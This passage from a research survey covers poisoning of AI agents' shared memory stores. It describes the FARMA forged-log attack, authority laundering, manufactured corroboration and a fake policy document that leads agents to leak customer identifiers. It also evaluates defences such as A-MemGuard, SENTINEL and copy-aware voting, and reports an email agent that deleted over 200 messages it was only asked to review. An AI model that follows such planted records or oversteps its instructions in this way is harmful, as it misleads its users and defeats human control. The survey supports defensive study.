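| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
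| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Most of the effect came from the repeated text, since adding a second user's name had little effect without a second copy of the table. So two copies of record B in the prompt could outweigh a more credible source for record A, even if both copies came from the same forged email. LEDGER's restate rule offers some protection because it adds the new event to an existing entry instead of creating a second one.

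Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained the smallest Gemma model to answer as the original model did without a repeated table, even when one was present, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In the comparison between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. They note that deleting the duplicate tables would also have worked in this simple test, but that duplicates are harder to identify in a real collection and should not be removed without considering their sources.

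## Settling conflicts by agreement, and repeated falsehoods

A store can also settle a conflict by counting records and choosing the value that most of them give. The argument for this rule runs as follows:

1. Each source is more likely to report the true value than any particular false one.
2. Sources make their mistakes independently, so an error by one source doesn't make the same error by another more likely.
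3. A slot has one true value and many possible false ones, so two sources that err independently will rarely give the same wrong value.
4. Agreement is therefore evidence, and the value with the most sources behind it is the most likely to be true.

In an agent's memory, the second premise often fails. To see how much depends on it, suppose that Northgate's account ends in either 4417 or 9082, that both are equally likely at first, and that each source is right 80% of the time. One report of 9082 makes that number 80% likely. If three independent sources report it, the probability becomes

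0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%

If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have given the same number whether it was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 80%. If they copy four times out of five and otherwise look up the account themselves, the probability rises only to 84%.

Suppose that after record B arrives, the agent saves a note that it has updated Northgate's details to 9082, and a model later condenses the week's work into a summary with the same number. The store then has three records for 9082 and one for 4417. If it treats all four as independent and 80% reliable, it calculates that 9082 is 94% likely to be correct. But the note and the summary both derive from record B, which came from a forged email. Counting the three as a single report produces a tie, and a store that breaks ties by date would still choose 9082, the wrong account.

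Models, like a naive count, can give too much weight to repetition. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repeating a table could lead models to favor it over a more credible source.

### Discounting copies

The usual remedy comes from research on combining databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to detect copying between sources and give copied values less weight, an approach now called copy-aware truth discovery. (A different Dong led the work on MINJA.)

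In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source gets all five right. Another gets three wrong, and two more sources copy from it, one exactly and the other with one more error. A majority vote therefore picks the wrong employer for three of the five scientists.

The method finds copiers by looking for shared errors. Two sources that don't copy each other will often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The table shows how large this difference is if sources are wrong 20% of the time, each slot has 100 possible wrong values, and copiers copy 80% of their entries. Dong and colleagues used these settings on real data.

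| What two sources have in common | Probability if they are independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.2² / 100 = 0.0004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.16 | 400 |

The software needs the true values to recognise shared errors, but it also needs to know which sources are copiers to find the true values. It therefore estimates who copied whom, takes a vote with copies discounted, uses the result to improve the estimates, and repeats until the answers stop changing. In the example, the first round gave an 87% probability of copying between the two most accurate sources, which happened to agree on three entries. The second round lowered this to 18%, while the probability for the real copiers stayed at 97% or more.

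The first source for a value gets a full vote. Each later source's vote is multiplied by 1 − cP once for every source already counted, where P is the probability of copying between the two sources and c is the share of entries that copiers copy. With c = 0.8 and P = 0.99, record B, the note and the summary would get 1, 0.21 and 0.04 votes, or 1.25 in total. Record A has one vote, so 9082 still wins narrowly. The same thing happened with one of the five scientists, an error that Dong and colleagues corrected by also giving more weight to sources that seemed accurate on other entries.

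They then tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A simple vote got 71% of the lists right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and weighting sources by accuracy as well raised it to 87%.

A simulated attack gave more mixed results. Against 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 attackers who copied everything from one another couldn't change any values. But when the lead attacker was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its entries, four attackers were enough to change one value, which is all someone would need to redirect one supplier's payments. Changing five values took more than 700 attackers.

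The method also needs sources that overlap on many slots, or it has no pattern of shared errors to find. The agent's note and the forged email may overlap on only one, Northgate's account number.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* tests several of these ideas on teams of language models. In its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, published in September 2026, six agents work for six rounds with one shared store. They receive short documents, read the store, and propose claims with citations. An admission policy then determines which claims enter the store. At the end, another copy of the same model, called the reader, answers a question using only the store.

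Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5 each ran 100 configurations. The researchers invented all the facts, so they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. In one scenario, two web pages name different people as the new head of a county board, and two rounds later an official register confirms one of them.

The main policies were:

- **Majority vote.** Despite its name, this policy accepts a claim if a single cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
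- **Independence checks.** These treat near-identical documents as copies, and the basic version requires support from two separate sources. The researchers also tested the copy-detection method of Dong and colleagues and a rule from *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) that sends claims with correlated support to review. All three versions made the same decisions with the three smaller models.
- **Model judge.** The model that plays the agents also reads each claim and its evidence and decides.
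- **Source-type gate.** This accepts a claim if a recent, authoritative document supports it and nothing contradicts it.

For each policy, the table gives the percentage of false claims it accepted, then the percentage of true ones. The row for independence checks uses the basic version.

| Policy | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
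| Independence checks | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Model judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 32 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Source-type gate | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

Only the source-type gate accepted a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, and it did not do so with Llama. The independence checks rejected most of the false claims, but they rejected an even larger share of the true ones, because a true claim often had only one source.

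The low figures for majority vote with Llama are misleading. Llama's agents kept restating the same falsehoods, usually without citing anything, and the vote rejected most of these restatements. But it accepted at least one copy in most cases, so the reader was exposed to false claims almost as often as with no policy.

With the gate, the reader gave a false value in 6% to 9% of configurations, depending on the model, and the true value in 58% to 65% of the configurations that had one. With the independence checks, it gave a false value in 11% to 18% and the true value in only 13% to 17%. Majority vote led to false answers in 34% to 45% of configurations, about as many as accepting everything did.

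A second part of the benchmark used 400 fixed test cases built from public fact-checking and citation data. As a judge, Claude Opus 5 wrongly accepted 8% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23% to 29% for the smaller models. But it was the least accurate judge, at 41%, because it held back so many good claims. Two simple classifiers trained on similar cases were about 65% accurate, while the best fixed rule was 37% accurate, so the evidence contained useful signals that the rules did not use.

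### Why the source-type gate did best

The gate's success depended on the scenarios. In many of them, the true value came from an official register and the false one from a web page, so the type of document was a good indicator of which was true. The reader found the true value 90% of the time in the two kinds of scenario that supplied an authoritative document, but never in a third kind, which did not supply one.

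The researchers tested this dependence by giving an agent a false claim and a second document that copied it. The table shows the percentage of the time that the agent then gave the false value.

| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Model judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
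| Independence vote | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Source-type gate | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Independence vote with perfect knowledge of copying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The independence vote identifies copies by their wording, so it counted a paraphrase as a second source. The gate rejected the paraphrase only because it was labelled "web text". When the researchers changed the label to that of a register document, the gate accepted the same kind of falsehood. In a real store, this label would be part of a record's metadata. If a writer can declare it, as record B's writer did with the supplier's portal, the gate does little to stop a forgery.

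A version that compared the documents' meanings instead of their wording did much better, giving false answers 10% and 15% of the time in the two reworded cases. But it also refused most true claims whose only extra support was a copy, whether word-for-word or reworded.

Knowing exactly which documents were copied from others is not enough to establish whether a claim is true. The policy in the last row accepted false claims made by two independent documents in 95% of cases, and true claims with independent support in 90%. The difference means little with so few cases, but the policy clearly did not separate true claims from false ones.

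The benchmark also tested whether agents spread falsehoods by reading the store and repeating what they found. With Claude Opus 5 and a policy of accepting everything, blocking the agents' access to the store cut proposed claims from 8.3 to 2.2 per configuration, but false claims in the store only fell from 28 to 27 over 60 configurations. In this test, repetition mostly added support for falsehoods that the documents had already supplied. The researchers didn't test how much this extra support helps a falsehood under a policy that counts support.

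A policy also could not depend on agents to report what they had copied. Their instructions required them to name any shared claim they relied on, but Qwen's agents never did so in the 60 main configurations.

All of these tests used invented scenarios, often with only ten configurations of each kind per model. The results show how each policy can fail, but not how often it would in a real company.

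### What a competing true record changes

When the store contained one false claim and no true one, the reader gave the false value in 97% to 99% of cases. Its instructions nearly required this, because they described the store as a collection of vetted beliefs and told the reader to use nothing else. A deployed agent might have other evidence or ask a person.

When a true claim was also present, the reader gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 29%. The models differed widely. Counting both kinds of answer, Qwen mentioned the false value in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 16%.

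This protection weakened as false claims accumulated. With three or more false claims beside one true claim, the reader gave only the false value in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. Every case with one false and one true claim came from a scenario where an official document later confirmed the truth, so a true record without such support may help less.

This is a reason for Northgate to keep record A available to the answering model. If the store deletes or hides record A after a vote, nothing is left to contradict record B, which is false.

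### A-MemGuard's consistency check

Agreement can also serve as a test of individual records. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, assume that most records in a store are honest, so a harmful one should lead the agent to a different conclusion from the rest. Their defence works after a search:

1. The model takes each retrieved record separately and reasons from it to a way of handling the current task.
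2. It condenses each line of reasoning into a short chain of things and the relations between them.
3. The software measures how far each chain differs from the others and drops any record whose chain differs too much.
4. It saves the rejected chain in a second store as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises it if it resembles one.

Wei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. AgentPoison's success rate on a health-record agent fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. On a question-answering agent, it fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. The success rate of an attack like MINJA fell from about 67% to about 25%.

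The abstract and the 2026 conference version of *A-MemGuard* both report a reduction of more than 95%. Some of the results for retrieving poisoned records support that figure, but the largest reduction in the main results for what the agent finally did is 94%. The defence also changed the health-record agent's accuracy on harmless tasks, by anywhere from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12.

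Retrieving more records made the defence stronger. In one set-up, the attack success rate was 42% when the agent retrieved two records and 4% when it retrieved eight. In the health-record study described earlier, retrieving more records helped the attacker by bringing harmful records back into the prompt. With this defence, it also brought in more honest records for the check to compare them with.

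With only records A and B to compare, there is no majority. Once the agent's note and the summary are added, three of the four records lead to 9082. The check could then drop record A and store a payment to the correct account as a mistake to avoid. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that A-MemGuard doesn't record which memories derive from which, so it can't detect that the three records have one origin. If a search returns only record B, the check has nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted the defence for its own tests, skips the check in that case.

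The Correlated Promotion Benchmark also tested A-MemGuard's consistency check, which rejected none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude Opus 5, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude Opus 5, the check held back about half of all claims, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones. Each false claim came with a document that supported it, so the check found the two consistent.

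The benchmark tested only part of A-MemGuard. It left out the lessons and applied the check to claims about to enter the store, whereas A-MemGuard normally checks retrieved records. The result still shows that consistency with a cited document is weak evidence for a claim if the document is false.

### FARMA and SENTINEL

An attacker who can write several records can produce the agreement that such a check requires. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called FARMA. It forges records of the agent's own reasoning, such as a log entry saying that an earlier step has already validated a batch of patient data. An agent that trusts the entry skips the validation.

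The attacker first plants three forged entries that imitate the agent's usual log. They contain no command, so a filter for suspicious instructions doesn't flag them. The attacker then adds ten more entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent, each referring to a longer history than the last. The added entries make the forgeries more likely to appear in a search, give the agent what looks like a track record to follow, and make forgeries the majority.

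The attacker needs write access to the store, for example through a compromised plugin, and must be able to set the metadata. Every forged entry names the agent as its source and has the trust label "verified". A store that assigned these fields itself could reject the false labels.

Karamchandani and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of agent, model and defence. The table shows the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini. A-MemGuard's figures are for the version that uses fixed rules instead of a model judge.

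| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The health-record results were the same with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and the version of A-MemGuard that uses a model judge also failed in every trial. The attack worked less often on the other two agents, which could see passages or product listings that might contradict the forged entries. This fits the benchmark's finding that a competing true claim protects the reader. The 100% figures may partly reflect a lack of competing true claims, since the comparison runs started with an empty store and the test doesn't seem to have added genuine records.

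SENTINEL is the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose. It has five layers, but only the last one, the Reasoning Guard, mattered against FARMA. Without it, the attack succeeded every time, and with it alone, the attack never did. The guard examines records that look like reasoning before they enter the store, and gives each one five scores from 0 to 1:

- whether an outside source supplied something that reads like an internal log
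- whether the record cites more earlier runs than the store contains
- how many stock phrases typical of forged logs it uses
- whether it claims a perfect record over a large number of runs
- whether its opening and format match known forgeries

The guard averages the five scores and rejects the record if the result is above 0.5. It rejected none of 326 genuine records.

The check on earlier runs addresses false agreement most directly, because it compares a claimed history with the real one. But FARMA's entries cite exactly as many precedents as the attacker has already planted, so this check presumably works only if the guard has kept the earlier forgeries out. The list of stock phrases comes from FARMA's own templates, which makes the 0% result less impressive. The guard would also let through a plain statement of fact, such as record B. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) instead looks for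 signs of coordination in the metadata of a whole batch of records.

Karamchandani and colleagues found in a preliminary test that the guard provided no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and could paraphrase the forged entries. They suggest adding a language model to check what each entry claims, but in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, model judges accepted between 32% and 100% of false claims.

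## How summarising removes a record's origin and doubt

A store can rank sources or discount copies only if its records still show where each claim came from. Summarising conversations as short facts often removes that information, along with any sign that the speaker was unsure.

### From a remark to a fact

Suppose record B began as a remark, not a forged email. On 2 April, a colleague tells the invoice agent some gossip about Northgate. The table shows what happens to the remark in a typical store.

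| Stage | Text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Message on 2 April | "Someone at the trade fair said Northgate has probably moved to a new account, ending 9082." | Nothing |
| Extraction | "Northgate has moved to a new account ending 9082." | The stranger, the colleague and "probably" |
| Dating | "Northgate's account ends 9082, from 2 April." | Any sign that 2 April is the date of the message, not of a change |
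| Prompt on 10 April | "Northgate's account ends 9082." | The date, if the application passes on only the text |

Developers ask the extraction model for short statements that make sense on their own, and dropping "someone at the trade fair said" seems to fit that request. The agent that pays the invoice then gets only the last line, which doesn't show that the number began as hearsay.

Real products remove a record's origin when they summarise. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Alex Kwon gave Mem0 a message that was mostly about a broken coffee machine but also mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator the previous Friday. Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026," which includes a calendar date but omits the speaker.

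### Authority that the origin never had

The fault in both examples is that a record gains authority that its origin did not have. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, define this in terms of what an agent may do with a claim. An agent may change a user's address because the user gave a new one, but not because a stranger's web page mentioned one. A record has too much authority when

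uses that the stored text implies ⊄ uses that the source permits

The text supports at least one use that the source does not. Zhan and colleagues call losing these distinctions "authority collapse" and exploiting that loss deliberately "authority laundering".

An accurate record can still mislead an agent. A calendar can show that Tuesday at 3 pm is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants a meeting then. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a web page that describes a product as approved. A record of what the page says is accurate, but it becomes harmful if the agent later treats the approval as its own company's decision.

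Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an attacker to launder a claim:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent reads the attacker's web page and saves a note in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own memory.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A trusted tool returns the attacker's text. For example, an agent might copy a false account number into the company's contacts database and later look it up there.
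- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants several records that seem to agree independently.

Louck tested these methods on eight models with several kinds of defence. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering* reproduces the overall attack success rates:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
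| Tracking which records derive from which | 0% | 47% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but had no effect on laundered ones, because the rewritten text no longer looked suspicious. Louck built both the attacks and the test versions of these defences, so the figures show a weakness in each approach but don't measure how often a particular product fails.

### How often summaries do this

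Kwon planted Alice's false promotion ten times in each of three stores. Mem0 and LangMem use a model to write short facts, while the third store, a control, kept every message verbatim. Mem0 and LangMem turned every remark into a statement without a speaker, and the control did this to none.

The control put "user:" in front of each message, which the scoring counted as naming a speaker, so the control could only score 0%. The test sentences were casual but not explicitly hedged, and most stated the promotion as a fact. The 100% therefore mainly shows that the products lost the speaker, not that they removed expressions of doubt.

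A smaller test gave Zep explicitly hedged statements about twelve people. Zep turned eleven of the twelve rumours into flat facts, but none of the "probably" statements. It also dropped the speaker from all twelve statements that named one. Zep kept the original messages, but a search could return the flat version.

Zhan and colleagues ran a much larger test and found a lower rate. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim, while in the other the same claim came only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then summarised every history using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from products such as Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta.

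On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not adopted. They kept 8.2% with enough information about their source to limit their use, and upgraded 17.8%, giving them too much authority. They therefore upgraded 68% of the claims they kept (17.8 / 26.0). As a share of all unadopted claims, upgrades ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The overall rate is therefore low mostly because the models leave the claim out, which is little protection when the agent is supposed to remember it, as with a supplier's new bank account. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, the upgrade rate under their simplest instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to keep any uncertainty and say who made the claim.

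Results can be much worse when the instructions ignore sources. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models to write helpful memories, but did not mention the information's origin in the instructions. In one set of tests, 96% to 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history or working practice.

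### What an agent does with a flat statement

To find out which part of the loss matters, Kwon left out the store and put one sentence about Alice directly into an agent's prompt. The agent controlled access to files and other resources. Alice was a viewer, the lowest of four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), but the sentence used one of seven wordings to describe her as an admin. The table shows the percentage of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

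| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| "System of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

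A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as authoritative for a given fact. Falsely naming it as the source had no more effect than the plain statement, which was already enough. Expressing doubt made a large difference, but naming a user as the source made a clear difference only with Claude Haiku.

The models granted every request that a real admin could make and refused those that needed an owner. The repeated 81% therefore reflects the mix of requests in the test, not how gullible the models are. In another test, with equal numbers of requests for editor, admin and owner access, the same behaviour gave a rate of 67%.

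When Alice was an admin but the memory falsely called her a viewer, all three models in that test refused a legitimate request every time, so the agents weren't simply inclined to grant requests. An agent that approved expenses reacted the same way to a figure whether it had no source, was attributed to a user, or was attributed to a forged authority.

Some expressions of doubt had little or no effect. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement, and Llama came close, at 68%. Claude Sonnet usually noted in its reasoning that the claim was unverified but granted the request anyway. A newer model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings.

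### Why source labels mattered in one study but not another

Schuster and colleagues found that source labels shifted the choices of all 13 models they tested, yet Kwon's agents mostly ignored such labels. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Differences in study design may better explain them, although neither study tested this.

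Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two equally plausible values, so the label was often the only good reason to prefer one. In Kwon's main experiment, the agent had only one claim and acted on it even when it was stated plainly, so a more impressive label could not increase its effect. An experiment could check this by giving the same model the same labelled record, first alone and then alongside a record that contradicts it.

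Another difference is that Schuster and colleagues recorded changes in the probability of each answer, whereas Kwon recorded only the final decision. If a label raised the probability of granting a request from 90% to 97%, that would count as a preference in Schuster's study but wouldn't show up in Kwon's.

### Warnings and a second source

A developer might try to restore the lost doubt by attaching an "unverified" tag to the record. Kwon tested this after Mem0 had stored Alice's false promotion. The tag reduced the share of requests that agents wrongly granted from 72%, a figure that again depends on the mix, to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model.

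The tag's effect also varied between models and tests. In a separate test without Mem0, it cut Claude Sonnet's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. With the Mem0 record, GPT-4o-mini responded to the tag better than Sonnet did. When the memory was correct, the tag made agents refer up to 74% of requests to a person unnecessarily. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped all wrong grants, but only because the agents referred every request, including those they could have decided correctly.

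Zhan and colleagues found that more specific labels worked better. When they gave agents a claim without its source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the text lowered this to 40.5%, and adding a separate field for the claim's correct authority level lowered it to 5.8%. Neither change reduced the agents' success on permitted tasks, but a general warning that memories might be unreliable reduced forbidden and permitted actions about equally.

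Another option is to keep the doubt in the sentence itself. Kwon told the extraction model to preserve hedges and attributions, which reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% without making agents more hesitant about statements that were originally made with confidence. This helps with honest remarks and careless rumours, but it doesn't stop an attacker who states a lie confidently.

The models recovered most clearly when they had a second source. Kwon gave three models access to a directory that listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory still described her as an admin. All three then made the right decision on every request without referring any. The prompt described the directory as authoritative, and it was always correct, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the directory were out of date or an attacker had changed it. For Northgate, the equivalent would be checking record B against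 the firm's own supplier database before paying.

### Stale facts without an attacker

A true remark can cause the same harm once it goes out of date. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice was an admin at first but later lost that role. If the conversation mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the promotion as an unqualified fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The scenarios were artificial, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is.

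Permissions are especially vulnerable because they often change in small ways. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may order lunches and coffee from one caterer. An approver later limits this to lunches, and an accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record grants no permission, but the memory writer adds its wording to the buyer's permission, and the agent places a forbidden order for refreshments.

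Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers on histories like this one, with no attacker. The table gives the average share of unauthorised requests that the agents carried out.

| How the model writes the memory | Free text | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| From the full history at once | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| By updating the previous memory after each session | 14.9% | 27.7% |

A model that updates its own earlier summary can't check it against the original messages, so a mistake carries over into every later version. Structured records made these mistakes easier to find but didn't prevent them. When such a record wrongly marked an action as allowed, the agents took it in 99.0% of trials.

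Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three sessions lowered the average rate for structured records from 27.7% to 4.3%. But in one small test, the protection didn't last. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

Cerruti and colleagues also cite a real case from February 2026 in which an email agent's software condensed its context and lost the owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

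### A document styled as company policy

A store can also lose a document's origin without any summarising. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepare reports together and share a vector store. An attacker uploads a document that reads like company policy and says reports should include customer numbers, although privacy rules forbid this. The store doesn't record who uploaded it. In later sessions, searches return the document alongside genuine policies, and the agents follow it.

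Ahad and colleagues tested 70 such documents for finance and healthcare. With GPT-OSS-20B, 65 of them increased the share of outputs that contained a forbidden identifier, by an average of 69 percentage points. In 59 of those 65 cases, the model's reasoning cited the false policy as its authority.

The size of the effect depends on how Ahad and colleagues counted. In one comparison, they found forbidden identifiers in 88% of outputs using a language model as judge, but in only 19% using a plain text search. They explain that many outputs referred to an identifier without using the exact term.

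Ahad and colleagues also ran four safety classifiers on the documents and on the agents' outputs. Neither Granite Guardian nor AprielGuard, which its developer trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged anything. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs. WildGuard flagged 30% of them, along with 14% of the documents at upload. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports zero detections for all four. The researchers had designed the documents to pass such filters, so these results don't show how often the classifiers would miss an ordinary attack.

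They are mainly concerned with what happens after someone notices the forbidden identifiers. The session logs show a model breaking the rules and no sign of an attack, so the company may retrain the model and leave the false policy in the store. They call this the Misattribution Gap. They tested it on 64 cases with three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures. One method attributed the failure to the model in every case, another did so in half, and the third was inconclusive in all of them. The abstract's claim that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases is true of only the first method.

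The paper also proves that an audit of the model alone can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a faulty model. The proof doesn't apply to an investigator who examines the memory store, where the document is still readable.

Ahad and colleagues propose labelling uploaded documents as external and keeping that label between sessions. But they acknowledge that if an agent summarises an external document, the store labels the summary as internal.

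## Showing the conflict instead of settling it in the store

Most of the rules described so far pick a winner before the answering model sees the records. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, a November 2026 study, makes the case for leaving that choice to the model. The argument has three premises:

1. A store settles a conflict with a crude rule, and an attacker may control the field that the rule uses.
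2. The model that reads the records can compare them and reason about which one to believe.
3. Passing on both records costs little more than passing on one.

If all three are true, the store should pass on both records and let the reader decide.

The first premise holds for rules based on dates or agreement, since attackers can forge dates and plant copies. It is weaker for rules based on fields that the system assigns. If the store has logged that one account number came from the finance manager and the other from an incoming email, even a simple ranking of channels picks the right one. A model given only the text of the two records lacks the information that rule uses. In the test by Shen and colleagues, models given a revoked instruction and its replacement without dates or status often followed the revoked one. The store therefore has to give the model the metadata along with the values.

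### The DebateGraph experiment

The study tested the second premise with DebateGraph, a store that uses a graph of dated facts. After a search, the software groups retrieved records that give different values for the same slot and ranks them. Records that nothing has superseded come first. Ties go to the later valid time, then to the higher trust score, then to the value with more writers behind it. The researchers compared two read rules:

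- **Collapse** passes on only the top-ranked record.
- **Surface** passes on the whole ranked list, with each record's writer, trust score, amount of supporting evidence and status.

The attacker can add records to the store but can't change existing ones or edit prompts. They also choose the timestamps on their own records, so under collapse they can decide which record wins.

The questions came from LoCoMo, a public set of ten long conversations. For 122 of 603 questions, the answer was a single value that the researchers could contradict. They added a false record containing a plausible value from elsewhere in the data, and dated it 30 days later so that recency favoured it. Three agents then debated each question for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer, on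 a scale from 0 to 1.

In the planned run, the search could consider at most 40 records. The table shows the results, with collapse before each arrow and surface after it.

| | Planned run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Most records the search could consider | 40 | 200 |
| Questions | 100, with 51 under attack | 122, all under attack |
| Questions where a conflict reached the prompt | 13 | 109 |
| F1 | 0.117 → 0.159 | 0.116 → 0.456 |
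| Successful attacks | 5 → 3 | 22 → 7 |

The planned run showed a small gain in accuracy. The fall from 5 to 3 successful attacks could easily be chance (p = 0.63). But the run barely tested the idea, because the search found the planted record for only 12 of the 51 questions under attack. The search ranked records by distance in the graph and trust score, not by relevance to the question. A person's name could have so many records attached that the search left out the useful one.

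With a limit of 200, surface clearly did better on both measures (p = 0.0003 for the attacks). It had fifteen fewer successful attacks, which can explain at most 15/122 = 0.12 of the 0.34 gain in F1, so most of the gain came from other questions. Under collapse, the agents presumably often declined to repeat the false value but couldn't give the true one because the store had withheld it.

The researchers published both runs, but they chose the higher limit after seeing what had gone wrong, so the later run is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same result. Surface also raised F1 with a second search method, by 0.143 at the higher limit. On questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised F1 by 0.111 on the 33 questions where a conflict reached the prompt, but showed no clear gain across all 100.

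These results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tried to repeat the test with a Llama model, but their access to it was too slow. They also didn't test an agent reading the records on its own, which is how a firm would probably run an invoice agent. The false records may have been fairly easy to spot, because they all came from a writer outside the debate and the prompt named each record's writer. A forger who could fill in the author field would use a familiar name.

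Giving the agents the whole conversation was still the most accurate approach. On the conflict questions with the lower limit, it reached an F1 of 0.609, while the best version of DebateGraph reached 0.384. But the full conversation took about 147,000 tokens per question, about 13 times as many as searching the graph. It fit only because the longest conversation was under 24,000 tokens, and a store that has grown for years wouldn't.

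### Why the write filter preferred falsehoods

DebateGraph also has a filter that scores records before storing them:

trust = writer's credibility × fit with the graph × (1 − penalty for contradiction)

A record fits well if the two things it links are already in the store and close together in the graph, and the relation between them is plausible. The filter accepts a record if its score is at least the median score of the records accepted before it.

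This filter accepted all 122 false records. After three repairs, it rejected 3 of them. The false records then scored 0.44, below the 0.83 for true restatements of known facts but still above the threshold of only 0.20.

Raising the threshold would have blocked new facts. All of the false values were already in the store, but only 53% of the true answers were. A true fact that nobody has mentioned before fits the graph poorly, so it scored lower than a false one made from values already in the store. Record B wouldn't have this advantage because 9082 is new to the store, but the number of any genuine new account would be new too.

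The filter also reduced accuracy. In the later run, turning it on lowered F1 by 0.075 and raised successful attacks from 7 to 9. Whenever the filter accepted a record that contradicted an older one, the store marked the older one as superseded. This happened 123 times, compared with 3 rejections, so the filter mostly marked true records as out of date.

### What models do with two conflicting records

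A reader that gets both records still has to notice the conflict and respond sensibly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 541 cases in which the stored information doesn't settle the question. (A different Yang led the work on MemoryDojo.) In one case, a written insurance policy and a verbal exception disagree about how to file a claim, and nothing shows whether the person who granted the exception had the authority to grant it.

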